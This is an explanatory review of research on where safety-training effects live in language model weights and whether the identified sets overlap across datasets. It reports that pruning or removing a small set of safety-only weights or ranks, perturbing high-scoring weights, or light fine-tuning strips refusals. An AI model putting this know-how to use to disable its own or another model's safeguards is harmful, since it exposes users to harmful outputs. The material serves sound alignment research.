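# Do the Parameters Behind AI Safety Training Overlap Across Tasks and Domains?

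## Weights, task vectors and how overlap is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. A model usually has billions of them. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a burglary. This safety training changes the weights, and researchers have tried to find the small share of them that refusals depend on. If these weights were the same for every kind of harm and every language, a developer could protect them and let the rest change freely. Protection would be much harder if researchers found different weights with each dataset of harmful requests.

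### The parts of a model

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers with the same design. Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-weight model from Meta, has 32 of them. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, write the step, with normalisation left out, as

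h_next = h + attention(h) + MLP(h + attention(h))

Attention moves information between tokens using four weight matrices (query, key, value and output). The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. In the Llama family, it has three matrices. The "gate" and "up" matrices each turn the token's list of numbers into a longer list. The model applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number in the gate's list, then multiplies the two lists number by number. The "down" matrix turns the result back into a list of the original length.

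A weight matrix is a grid in which the weight in row i and column j sets how much the j-th incoming number adds to the i-th outgoing number. A neuron is a row or column of this grid, so it contains thousands of weights. Researchers who look for safety in a model's weights disagree on which unit to look for. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods, which pick out single weights, neurons, runs of consecutive layers, and entries of the add-on matrices that a low-compute form of fine-tuning produces. "One percent of the model" therefore means something different for each method.

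### Safety training, and how later training erodes it

Safety training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, including refusals. Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model learns from human ratings to score answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. *HyperSafe* (2026) also lists Constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles replaces much of the human rating. To test the result, researchers send the model a list of harmful requests and measure the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share it complies with. Another language model usually judges whether it complied.

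Anyone who adapts a finished model to a new job, such as writing database queries, fine-tunes it: training continues from the existing weights on new examples. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), is cheaper. It leaves the original matrix W₀ as it was and learns two thin matrices whose product goes on top:

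W = W₀ + BA

LoRA trains two matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, where r is small, and adds their product BA to the weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and r = 8, it trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adding BA still changes nearly every weight in the matrix.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, and its ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The ASR still reached 52.7% with the 100 examples whose gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights) conflicted least with safety, so unlucky examples do not explain the rise. With LoRA, the ASR was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000.

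The LoRA figure is clearer evidence because full fine-tuning also damaged the model in other ways. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and 5,000 examples lowered it to 28.0%. The LoRA model still scored 65.3% after 5,000 examples while complying with nearly half of the harmful requests, so its loss of safety was not a side effect of general breakdown.

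The size of the effect varies a great deal. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained five models on five harmless tasks with a light form of LoRA. The two Llama 2 models started at an ASR of zero and never went above 1.3%. Mistral 7B started at 11.7% and ended between 9.6% and 21.3%, depending on the task. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, made 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two other models and found a substantial increase for every combination of model and dataset. They also repeated each run with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings gave an ASR of 73% with one seed and 82% with another, so a gap of a few points between two single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

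Fraser and colleagues then had one of the models write its own answers to the same questions and fine-tuned it on those. Harmful compliance rose far less. The damage therefore seems to come more from new content or style in the answers than from a few more training steps.

### Three meanings of "safety-relevant"

Papers call weights "safety-relevant" on three different grounds, and much apparent disagreement between them comes from this.

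The most literal reason to count a weight as a safety parameter is that safety training changed it. But the share of weights that training changes depends on how the computer stores numbers, and can be a few percent of a model or practically all of it. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) first ran ordinary fine-tunes with weights in a common 16-bit format, and 77 to 98% of the weights never changed because the format rounded small changes away. With 32-bit weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

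Other researchers count a weight as safety-relevant if removing it damages safety. They score every weight on harmful requests, set the highest-scoring ones to zero and check whether refusals drop. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) describes earlier work that found sparse regions of such weights, and adds that holding them fixed during fine-tuning was not enough to keep a model safe.

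The third ground is restoration, meaning that copying the weight back from the original model repairs safety after fine-tuning has eroded it. Yang and colleagues' repair method compares how the original and fine-tuned models represent harmful prompts internally, then finds the weights that would bring the two representations closest together if restored. It copies back at most 0.2% of the weights per round for up to 20 rounds. Over 125 fine-tuned models, most of which had some harmful examples mixed into their training data, average ASR fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.9%. The set of weights to restore depends on the particular damage being repaired, because copying back a weight that fine-tuning never changed does nothing, even if refusals depend heavily on that weight.

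A hypothetical model with four weights shows how much the three sets can differ. It refuses a harmful request whenever a × b is greater than d.

| Weight | Before safety training | After safety training | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, strength of the "this is harmful" signal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b, link from that signal to refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c, politeness of the wording | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
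| d, pull towards answering | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Before safety training, a × b is 0, which is less than 1, so the model complies. Safety training changes b and c, which raises a × b to 2, and the model refuses. The changed set is therefore {b, c}. Setting either a or b to zero in the safety-trained model ends the refusals, but zeroing c or d does not, so the removal set is {a, b}. Harmless fine-tuning then raises d to 3, and the model complies again. Freezing a, b and c during fine-tuning would not have prevented this. Only returning d to its old value restores refusal, so the restoration set is {d}.

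Something similar seems to happen in real models. Guo and colleagues took a model with extra refusal training, fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, and decoded its internal state at each layer on harmful prompts. The signal for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words now rose earlier and ended higher. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate of such models back to 0%, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had erased what the model had learned about harm.

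Some restoration experiments copy activations, the numbers that neurons output while the model runs, instead of weights. Chen and colleagues copied them from a safety-trained model into one without that training. Copying the activations of about 20,000 MLP neurons, 3 to 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safety gain, while copying those of equally many random neurons recovered none. The random control matters because copying enough activations always restores the behavior. Guo and colleagues restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance signals by copying the whole state after the final layer, where almost no computation remains. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, safety training could act only by rescaling activations inside the MLP layers, so the experiment could not have found a mechanism in the attention weights. Copying activations also carries over everything that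 earlier layers have computed, which copying the same neurons' weights would not do.

### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave a name to the total change that fine-tuning makes. Write all the weights of a model as one long list θ. The task vector is

τ = θ_finetuned − θ_base

where θ_base is the checkpoint from which fine-tuning started. Adding it to a model, scaled by a number λ, gives θ + λτ. With λ = 1 and the original base this is simply the fine-tuned model again; a negative λ pushes the model away from the task.

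Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left toxicity at 4.8%. In image models, the vectors for different tasks were close to orthogonal (cosine near zero), except where the tasks were similar, such as two digit-reading tasks. A safety vector is calculated the same way, by subtracting the weights of a version without safety from those of a safety-trained model. Adding it to a fine-tuned model is one way to restore refusals. Merging several specialist models also builds on this arithmetic.

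All of this requires that the two models share a starting checkpoint. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that reordering a layer's hidden units, and the neighbouring matrices to match, moves the weights without changing what the network computes. Two models trained from scratch have unrelated orderings, so the weight at position 5,000 in one doesn't correspond to the weight at position 5,000 in the other. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint keep its ordering.

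Subtracting the wrong base model is an easy mistake to make. Altaf found that a released fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base, which means the two did not share a starting point. Their difference still looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update on a standard measure of how concentrated an update is (0.077, compared with 0.080 for the real update).

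### Overlap between sets, and what chance produces

Suppose one dataset yields a safety set A and another a safety set B. Intersection over union (IoU, or the Jaccard index) is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 to 1, but a value is hard to interpret without knowing the IoU expected for two random sets. If each set holds a fraction p of all the weights, two random sets share a fraction p² on average and together cover 2p − p². Dividing the shared fraction by the combined fraction gives an expected IoU of p/(2 − p).

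In a model with 7 billion weights, two random sets that each hold 1% of the weights (70 million) share about 700,000 by chance. Together they cover 139.3 million, so their expected IoU is 0.005. An IoU of 0.10 looks low, but two safety sets of this size with that IoU would share 12.7 million weights, which is 18% of each set and 18 times the number expected by chance. For sets that each hold 20% of the weights, the same IoU would be slightly below chance.

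| Size of each set | Chance IoU | Chance one-sided overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |

One-sided overlap, |A ∩ B| / |A|, is the share of A that also lies in B. Its chance level is the fraction of the model's weights in B. It is the better measure when the sets differ in size. For example, if A contains 1% of the weights and B contains those plus another 4%, the one-sided overlap is 1 but the IoU is 0.2.

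Overlap above the level expected for random sets is weak evidence of shared safety weights, because important weights may be concentrated in certain layers or rows whatever the data. If two methods each drew their 1% at random from the same tenth of the model, the expected IoU would be 0.053, ten times the chance level. A fair comparison therefore needs the overlap with a set found using unrelated data as a floor, and the overlap between two runs on the same kind of data as a ceiling.

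Index overlap of this kind is also unreliable for LoRA's thin matrices, A and B. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) points out that BA equals (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix R, so infinitely many pairs of A and B give the same update. Two training runs could therefore produce identical updates but share hardly any large entries in A.

Subspace overlap avoids the problem by comparing directions. A weight update is itself a matrix, and singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, splits it into simple patterns ranked by strength, each with its own output direction. The measure takes the k strongest output directions of each update, squares the cosine between every direction in one group and every direction in the other, adds the squares and divides by k:

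overlap = ‖U_Aᵀ U_B‖² / k

The columns of U_A and U_B are the two groups of directions. The result is 0 if the groups are orthogonal and 1 if they span the same space. Random directions in a space of m dimensions give k/m on average, so the chance level depends heavily on the shape of the matrix. With k = 16, it is 0.125 where m is 128 and 0.003 where m is 4,864. Both values of m occur in Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of two small models that Altaf tested.

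The overlap expected by chance in these models, averaged over all matrices, was 0.02 to 0.04. Two runs on the same kind of data with different seeds overlapped by 0.26 to 0.51. Runs on entirely different data (instructions, Wikipedia text, Python code) still overlapped by 0.12 to 0.22, several times chance. But when those updates were flattened into vectors and compared as task vectors are, their cosines were only 0.003 to 0.006. Altaf concludes that all fine-tuning uses certain general directions.

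In a control experiment with DPO, one model was trained on pairs of answers with their real preference labels, and another on the same pairs with half of the labels swapped at random, which left no consistent preference to learn. Their subspace overlap was 0.27, compared with 0.28 for two runs on real preferences. An overlap well above k/m between a safety update and a mathematics update may therefore come only from the training process. These runs used small models and no dedicated safety data, but the same doubt applies to any subspace comparison without such a control.

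Even a good overlap measure shows only whether the safety sets found or changed in one domain coincide with those in another. It does not show whether a model stays safe if fine-tuning leaves those sets alone. In the four-weight model, refusals for every type of harm could depend on the same a and b, giving a perfect IoU of 1, yet freezing both would not have stopped d from rising. Conversely, refusals about violence and refusals about fraud could depend on separate weights, with an IoU near zero, and freezing both groups might keep the model safe.

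## Finding a sparse set of safety weights in one model

The idea that refusals depend on a small, identifiable share of a model's weights owes most to Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They studied the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained extensively for safety, and took their tools from pruning, the practice of shrinking a network by deleting weights it can do without. A pruning method scores every weight and deletes the lowest. Wei and colleagues were interested in the highest. They scored each weight twice, once on refusals and once on ordinary answers, and looked for weights that scored high only on refusals. (Their paper calls single weights "neurons".)

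The 7B model itself generated the refusals. AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions, supplied 420 prompts for scoring and 100 for testing. The ordinary answers came from Alpaca, with anything related to safety removed.

### How the scores work

SNIP, the first of the two scores, estimates how much a model's prediction of a given answer would change if one weight were zero:

SNIP(w) = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

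L is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, and the gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L changes with w. Setting w to zero moves it by |w|, so multiplying |w| by that rate gives the approximate change in L. The absolute value discards the direction of the change, so a weight whose removal would make refusals more likely can score as high as one whose removal would make them less likely.

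Wanda needs no gradient. For the weight in row i and column j of a matrix, it is

Wanda(w_ij) = |w_ij| × ‖x_j‖

where ‖x_j‖ is the overall size of the j-th incoming number across all the tokens of the answers. This estimates how much the matrix's immediate output would change without the weight, whether or not the rest of the model makes any use of that output.

An invented example shows how the scores behave. Take one row of four weights, and count the top two on each score as important.

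| Weight | Value | Gradient size, refusals | SNIP, refusals | SNIP, ordinary answers | Input size, refusals | Wanda, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | 2.0 |
| w₂ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| w₃ | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 3.0 |
| w₄ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.4 |

SNIP gives the safety set {w₁, w₂} and the utility set {w₁, w₃}. The set difference removes every member of the utility set from the safety set, leaving the safety-only set {w₂}. This excludes w₁, the weight that matters most for refusals, because it also matters for ordinary answers. Wanda would put w₃ in the safety set instead of w₂ because w₃ receives large inputs, even though its small gradient means that the refusal hardly depends on its contribution. w₄ has the steepest gradient, but its SNIP score is low because the weight is already close to zero, so deleting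 it changes little.

As in this example, Wei and colleagues ranked weights within each row rather than across the whole model, so every row in every layer contributes the same share of its weights to the safety set. Only the subtraction can make the safety-only set denser in one layer than in another. The layers where it is densest are those where the safety and utility weights differ most, which are not necessarily the layers that refusals depend on most.

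Their third tool, ActSVD, works on directions instead of single weights. It feeds the inputs from a set of answers through a matrix W and uses singular value decomposition to find the output directions that carry most of the result. Doing this for refusals and for ordinary answers gives two projections, Π_s and Π_u, each of which keeps only the part of an output that lies in its own directions. The safety-only part of the matrix is then

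ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves an output unchanged. The formula keeps the part of W's output that lies in the refusal directions, then removes any of that part that also lies in the ordinary directions. Subtracting ΔW from W removes a few directions, which Wei and colleagues call "ranks". Like a LoRA update, this can change nearly every weight in the matrix, so the share of ranks removed is not the share of weights changed.

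### What removal did to Llama 2

Removing a set of safety-only weights, less than 3% of the total, raised the 7B model's attack success rate (ASR) on plain harmful requests from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six tests of reading, reasoning and common sense stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the intact model. Removing about 2.5% of the ranks, fewer than 100 out of 4,096, also greatly raised ASR and preserved most of the accuracy. Results for the 13B model were similar.

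Removing the raw safety set, meaning the weights with the highest safety scores before any subtraction, also ended refusals, but accuracy fell to about 0.35. Removing the single top-ranked safety direction from each matrix lowered accuracy to 0.38. In both cases the model did about as well as guessing, which would score about 0.375 because three of the six tests offer two answers and three offer four. The weights that matter most for refusing a request are largely weights the model needs to produce any sensible answer.

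The loss of ability looks less "mild" when measured against the same guessing level. When ASR on plain requests passed 90%, accuracy was 0.51, so the model had lost about a third of its margin over guessing. Removing smaller sets of safety-only weights reduced accuracy less, but the 7B model then still refused most plain requests and failed mainly under deliberate attack.

The study counted an answer as harmful compliance if it lacked the usual refusal phrases, so gibberish would count. This makes the ASR of the broken models nearly meaningless, but it is less of a problem for the safety-only sets, because those models could still answer questions. It is harder to rule out that some of the weights affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. Wei and colleagues got similar results when they scored the weights again using only the opening judgement of each refusal (such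 as "I am sorry").

Two checks support the safety scores. Deleting the weights with the lowest safety scores left the 7B model's accuracy largely stable and made it slightly harder to attack, whereas deleting a random 10% pushed accuracy below 0.5. This check did not succeed everywhere, because deleting the weights with the lowest Wanda scores made the 13B model easier to attack. Wei and colleagues also tested attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell harmful from harmless instructions, and the classifiers for over half of the 1,024 heads were more than 95% accurate. Yet removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers weakened refusals less selectively than removing the safety-only set. Many parts of the model contain information about harm, even though refusals do not especially depend on them.

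Wei and colleagues suggested that this sparsity might explain why light fine-tuning undoes safety so easily, although freezing the safety weights gave little protection in their test. They tested only two models from one family, using harmful requests from one list.

### How far safety and utility overlap

The sizes of the sets give a rough estimate of overlap across the whole model. Wei and colleagues took the top 1% of weights by safety score and the top 1% by utility score. In the 7B model, 0.63% of all weights were only in the safety set and 0.37% were in both sets. The one-sided overlap, meaning the share of the safety set that is also in the utility set, was therefore 37%. The IoU was about 0.23, compared with 0.005 expected by chance. In the 13B model, the one-sided overlap was 34%. The two sets share far more weights than expected by chance, though most of the safety set lies outside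 the utility set.

Safety and utility weights overlapped less in MLP layers than in attention layers, and so did the subspaces of the leading 100 safety directions and the leading 100 utility directions. Chance explains a small part of the difference in subspace overlap. In Llama 2 7B, the overlap expected by chance is 0.024 for the attention matrices, which have 4,096 output dimensions, and 0.009 for the MLP gate and up matrices, which have 11,008. The result for single weights is more reliable because weights were ranked within rows, which makes the chance IoU the same in every matrix. Wei and colleagues took the lower overlap to mean that MLP layers encode safety and utility more separately.

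Ranking weights within each row and then subtracting will tend to produce larger safety-only sets where the overlap is low, so it will tend to favour MLP layers. In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) reused the set difference on the same 7B model and found that the down-projection matrices of the MLP layers were the most prominent.

### Where later methods find safety

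Rather than modifying weights, Chen and colleagues, whose study later appeared as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, compared a model's activations before and after safety training. They ran both versions on the same text, measured the difference in each neuron's activation at every generated token, and ranked neurons by the root mean square of those differences. A high score means that safety training changed the neuron's activity, and the restoration experiments described earlier showed that the top 20,000 neurons affect behaviour.

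In Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the safety neurons were spread over many layers but were most common in the deep layers, near the output. In Gemma 7B, most were in the first and last layers. Chen and colleagues suspect that Gemma's different architecture is the reason. Five training runs with different random seeds produced safety neurons that overlapped by more than 95%.

They also repeated the search after training models to be helpful. About 15,000 neurons appeared in both the safety set and the helpfulness set. If each set held 20,000 neurons, as in their other experiments, the IoU was 0.6, compared with about 0.03 for random sets of that size in Llama 2. Copying the helpful model's activations into the shared neurons of the safety-trained model made it more helpful and less safe, and copying in the opposite direction did the reverse. A set difference would discard these shared neurons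 even though they affect safety. Likewise, the 3% in Wei and colleagues' result is the share of weights left after subtracting those that ordinary answers also use, not the total share that refusals rely on.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used another definition of safety neurons, as whole rows or columns of weights that are consistently important when the model handles harmful queries. They measured a neuron's importance by how much the model's internal state changes when that neuron is switched off. By their count, safety neurons make up less than 1% of the model.

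A 2026 method points to attention. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Expected Safety Impact (ESI):

ESI(w) = |σ(w) × ∂S/∂w|

S is the average safety of the model's own answers to harmful prompts. A second model, in most experiments the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, estimates the probability that each answer is safe. Gradients can't pass through the choice of a single token, so the method replaces each chosen token with a weighted blend of tokens. The other factor, σ(w), is a standard deviation of weight values in the stored model, used as a proxy for how far later training is likely to move the weight.

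SNIP measures distance by the weight's own size and uses the loss on a fixed refusal text. ESI replaces both the distance measure and the loss. It also doesn't subtract weights that matter for ordinary answers, so its top weights may be just as important for those answers.

To test the score, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the top-ranked weights and measured ASR on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful text requests not used to compute the score. GPT-4o graded the answers on a five-point scale, and only full compliance counted, so gibberish could not raise the ASR. The table gives the ASR in percent when each method chose 1% of the weights.

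| Model | No noise | Random weights | Zhao and colleagues' method | Wanda | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 15.3 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 16.2 | 16.9 | 31.8 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (base) | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 3.2 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 21.2 | 38.4 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |

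Disturbing random weights had little effect, so all of the methods had found weights that mattered in the safety-trained models. Disturbing the weights ESI selected had the largest effect each time, but the test suits ESI, which estimates the effect of disturbing a weight, while SNIP and Wanda estimate the effect of deleting one. ESI also found weights in Qwen2.5 whose disturbance made the model comply with harmful requests more often, even though this base model had gone through no explicit safety training. The ESI score therefore identifies weights that influence harmful compliance, whether or not that influence came from safety training.

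In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on refusals, updating only the 1% of weights with the highest ESI. The attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 41.2% to 5.2%, close to the 4.0% from training every weight. Training a random 1% of weights lowered it only to 32.7%.

In ordinary ("dense") models, the high scores were concentrated in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices of attention, though many were also in the MLPs there. In mixture-of-experts models, the last two rows of the table, they were concentrated in the late layers. These models replace each MLP with a group of MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The study adds up the scores of all weights in a layer, which favours parts with many weights. Experts hold most of the weights in these models, so their size may help explain the result. Size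 cannot explain the result for dense models in the same way, because a value matrix in Llama 3 8B has about 4 million weights, while the MLP in the same layer has 176 million.

### What the disagreement means

The studies' findings seem to conflict on whether safety weights lie in deep MLP neurons, MLP down matrices or middle-layer value matrices. Part of the conflict comes from how they searched. Chen and colleagues searched only among MLP neurons, and Wei and colleagues ranked weights within rows, which could not have shown that one layer matters more than another. The models also differ. In Llama 2 7B each attention head has its own value weights, while in Llama 3 8B four heads share one set. Each value weight in Llama 3 8B therefore feeds four heads, which could raise its ESI even if the two models refuse in the same way.

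Even on one model, the scores would disagree because they estimate different things. Suppose the gradients in the four-weight example also held for judged safety. The weights belong to one matrix and have the same σ, so ESI would rank them by gradient alone and select {w₄, w₂}, while SNIP selected {w₁, w₂}. The IoU is 1/3, but neither selection is wrong, because w₁ is the most damaging weight to delete and w₄ is the most damaging to change by a small amount.

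Weights in different locations can also belong to a single mechanism. Value matrices determine what information attention carries from one token to another, for instance from a harmful word to the point where the answer begins. MLP neurons in later layers could then turn that information into the words of a refusal. Damage to either the value matrices or the neurons would weaken refusals, and a method sensitive to only one of them would identify only that one. Researchers could test this by perturbing the weights that ESI marks and measuring whether Chen and colleagues' neurons respond differently to harmful prompts. Qi and colleagues compared the methods by their effect on ASR, which does not show whether the weights are linked or how many of them the rankings share.

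Redundant neurons are another source of disagreement between methods. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten models that accept both images and text. To test a candidate neuron, they replaced its activation with its average on harmless queries and measured how much less likely the model became to open with a refusal. They then held all the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and searched again, for three rounds in total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons for text requests. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38 to 78% of the final set, because some neurons took over only once others were held at their averages. Methods that search only once, such as SNIP, Wanda and ESI, could miss these backups, and two methods might each find a different part of the same redundant group.

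The neurons that Li, Zhang and colleagues found were mostly in the MLP gates of the middle layers, yet another location. Their search for text neurons left out the outputs of the down matrices, so it is not evidence against Karamat and Chamon's result. Their findings do strengthen the doubt about wording, because in some of the ten models, silencing the neurons removed the standard refusal phrases much more often than it changed a judge's verdict on whether the model had refused. A method that counts phrases and a method that uses a judge could therefore select different weights even if they were otherwise identical.

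One method's list of weights should not be treated as a model's complete safety region. SNIP's top 1% in Llama 3 8B left out weights that, when disturbed, raised ASR by another 21 points. A developer who protected only that list would leave those weights exposed. The 3% figure also depends on the score, the cut-off and what counts as ordinary ability. But disagreement between methods is poor evidence that safety has no stable location, because the studies changed the score, the unit and often the model at the same time. Chen and colleagues found an overlap of more than 95% between training runs that differed only in their random seed, which shows that one method can repeatedly find the same neurons.

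## Ten safety datasets applied to the same model

Even if a method repeatedly finds the same safety parameters, the result may depend on the harmful requests used in the search. Li and colleagues compared four methods, keeping each model fixed and varying the requests.

They list three properties that a useful safety set (they write "safety region") should have. Reliability means that changing the set changes how the model responds to harmful requests. Locality means that changing it doesn't affect the model's other abilities. Convergent identifiability means that the set depends on the model and not on the data, so a method should find the same weights with any dataset of harmful requests, even if the datasets cover different types of harm.

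Earlier studies had tested reliability and locality, at least in part. For example, Zhao and colleagues switched off about 0.5% of the neurons in Llama 2 7B, and the average ASR over three lists of harmful requests rose from 4.2% to 87.2%. The average score on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons gave an average ASR of 6.0% and an average score of 35.6%. According to Li and colleagues, nobody had checked convergent identifiability.

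### The methods and the datasets

Li and colleagues treat SNIP and Wanda, which rank single weights, as one method and add three others: SafeNeuron, NLSR and SafeLayer.

For each harmful query, Zhao and colleagues' method, SafeNeuron, ranks neurons by the effect of switching them off. The released code selects the 1,000 neurons with the largest effect in each attention query, key and value matrix, and the top 2,000 in each MLP up and down matrix. In Llama 2 7B, these attention matrices have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so about a quarter of their neurons are selected for any one harmful query. The safety set contains only the neurons selected for every query in the dataset, so a single unusual query can exclude a neuron that was selected for all the others.

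Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, look for safety in the thin matrices A and B of a LoRA update. They train one update on harmless answers, continue with preference training, and then extrapolate:

W_ref = (1 + β) W_pref − β W_sft

With β = 0.9, this adds another 90% of the change that preference training made, and the reference model it produces refuses nearly all harmful requests. The method then runs harmful prompts and refusals through the update, keeps the directions that account for most of the output, and marks the largest 20% of the entries in each matrix. Yi and colleagues call these entries neurons. When fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, the method repairs the model by replacing its marked entries with those of the reference model.

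For each method, Li and colleagues began with the dataset its inventors had used, then drew nine more of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of questions and answers labelled by type and severity of harm. Each dataset mixed many types of harm. SNIP and Wanda used 128 prompts per dataset, SafeNeuron 200 and NLSR 2,000. Each method's ten datasets therefore come from only two sources, or one for NLSR, whose inventors had also used PKU-SafeRLHF.

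### Overlap across all ten datasets

The ten-way IoU is the number of weights (or neurons) in all ten sets divided by the number in at least one. It would be 1 if all ten sets were identical. In each cell of the table, the IoU before the arrow is for the full safety sets, and the one after it is for the safety-only sets. Li and colleagues made the safety-only sets by removing a utility set, which they found by applying the same method to ordinary Alpaca instructions.

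| Model | SNIP | Wanda | SafeNeuron | NLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29–0.42 → 0.17–0.24 | 0.57–0.72 → 0.27–0.35 | 0.62 → 0.16 | not tested |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.28–0.42 → 0.15–0.24 | 0.55–0.70 → 0.25–0.33 | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | not tested | not tested | 0.58 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.30–0.42 → 0.20–0.26 | 0.56–0.69 → 0.28–0.37 | 0.57 → 0.17 | 0.01 → 0.001 |
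| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.35–0.46 → 0.21–0.26 | 0.57–0.69 → 0.26–0.37 | 0.48 → 0.14 | 0.45 → 0.09 |

The ranges for SNIP and Wanda come from different cut-offs. In Llama 2 7B, the SNIP figure rose from 0.29 for the top 1% of weights to 0.42 for the top 9%. Redrawing the original dataset with five random seeds barely changed the results.

Li and colleagues call this overlap low to moderate and conclude that the methods seem to find "dataset-specific patterns rather than universal safety mechanisms". That conclusion depends heavily on how one interprets a ten-way IoU.

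In a hypothetical example, ten sets contain 100 weights each. All ten share the same 80 weights, and the other 20 in each set appear in no other set. Any two sets have 80 weights in common and 120 in total, so their pairwise IoU is 0.67. Across all ten, the shared part is still 80, but the union is 80 + 200 = 280. The ten-way IoU is therefore 0.29, the same as the SNIP figure for Llama 2 7B, even though any two sets in the example share four fifths of their weights.

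Real sets need not look like this, since a weight outside the common core may appear in several of them. But if the ten sets are equal in size and their ten-way IoU is 0.29, their average pairwise IoU must be at least 0.50. With that ten-way IoU, the sets together contain only about 3.4 times as many weights as their core, so the extra weights in each set must either be few or also appear in other sets. Both raise the overlap between pairs. The average pairwise IoU is lowest when each extra weight occurs in three or four of the ten sets.

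| Sets | Ten-way IoU | Lowest possible average pairwise IoU | Pairwise IoU of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, Llama 2 7B, top 1% | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Wanda, Llama 2 7B, top 1% | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.005 |
| NLSR, Llama 3 8B, top 20% | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| NLSR, Mistral 7B, top 20% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

So two SNIP sets from different datasets share, on average, at least two thirds of their weights, while random sets would share 1%. "Dataset-specific patterns" therefore overstates how much the sets differ. Only the Mistral result for NLSR shows low overlap however it is interpreted, because a ten-way IoU of 0.01 limits the core shared by all ten sets to about a tenth of each set.

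### What remains without the utility set

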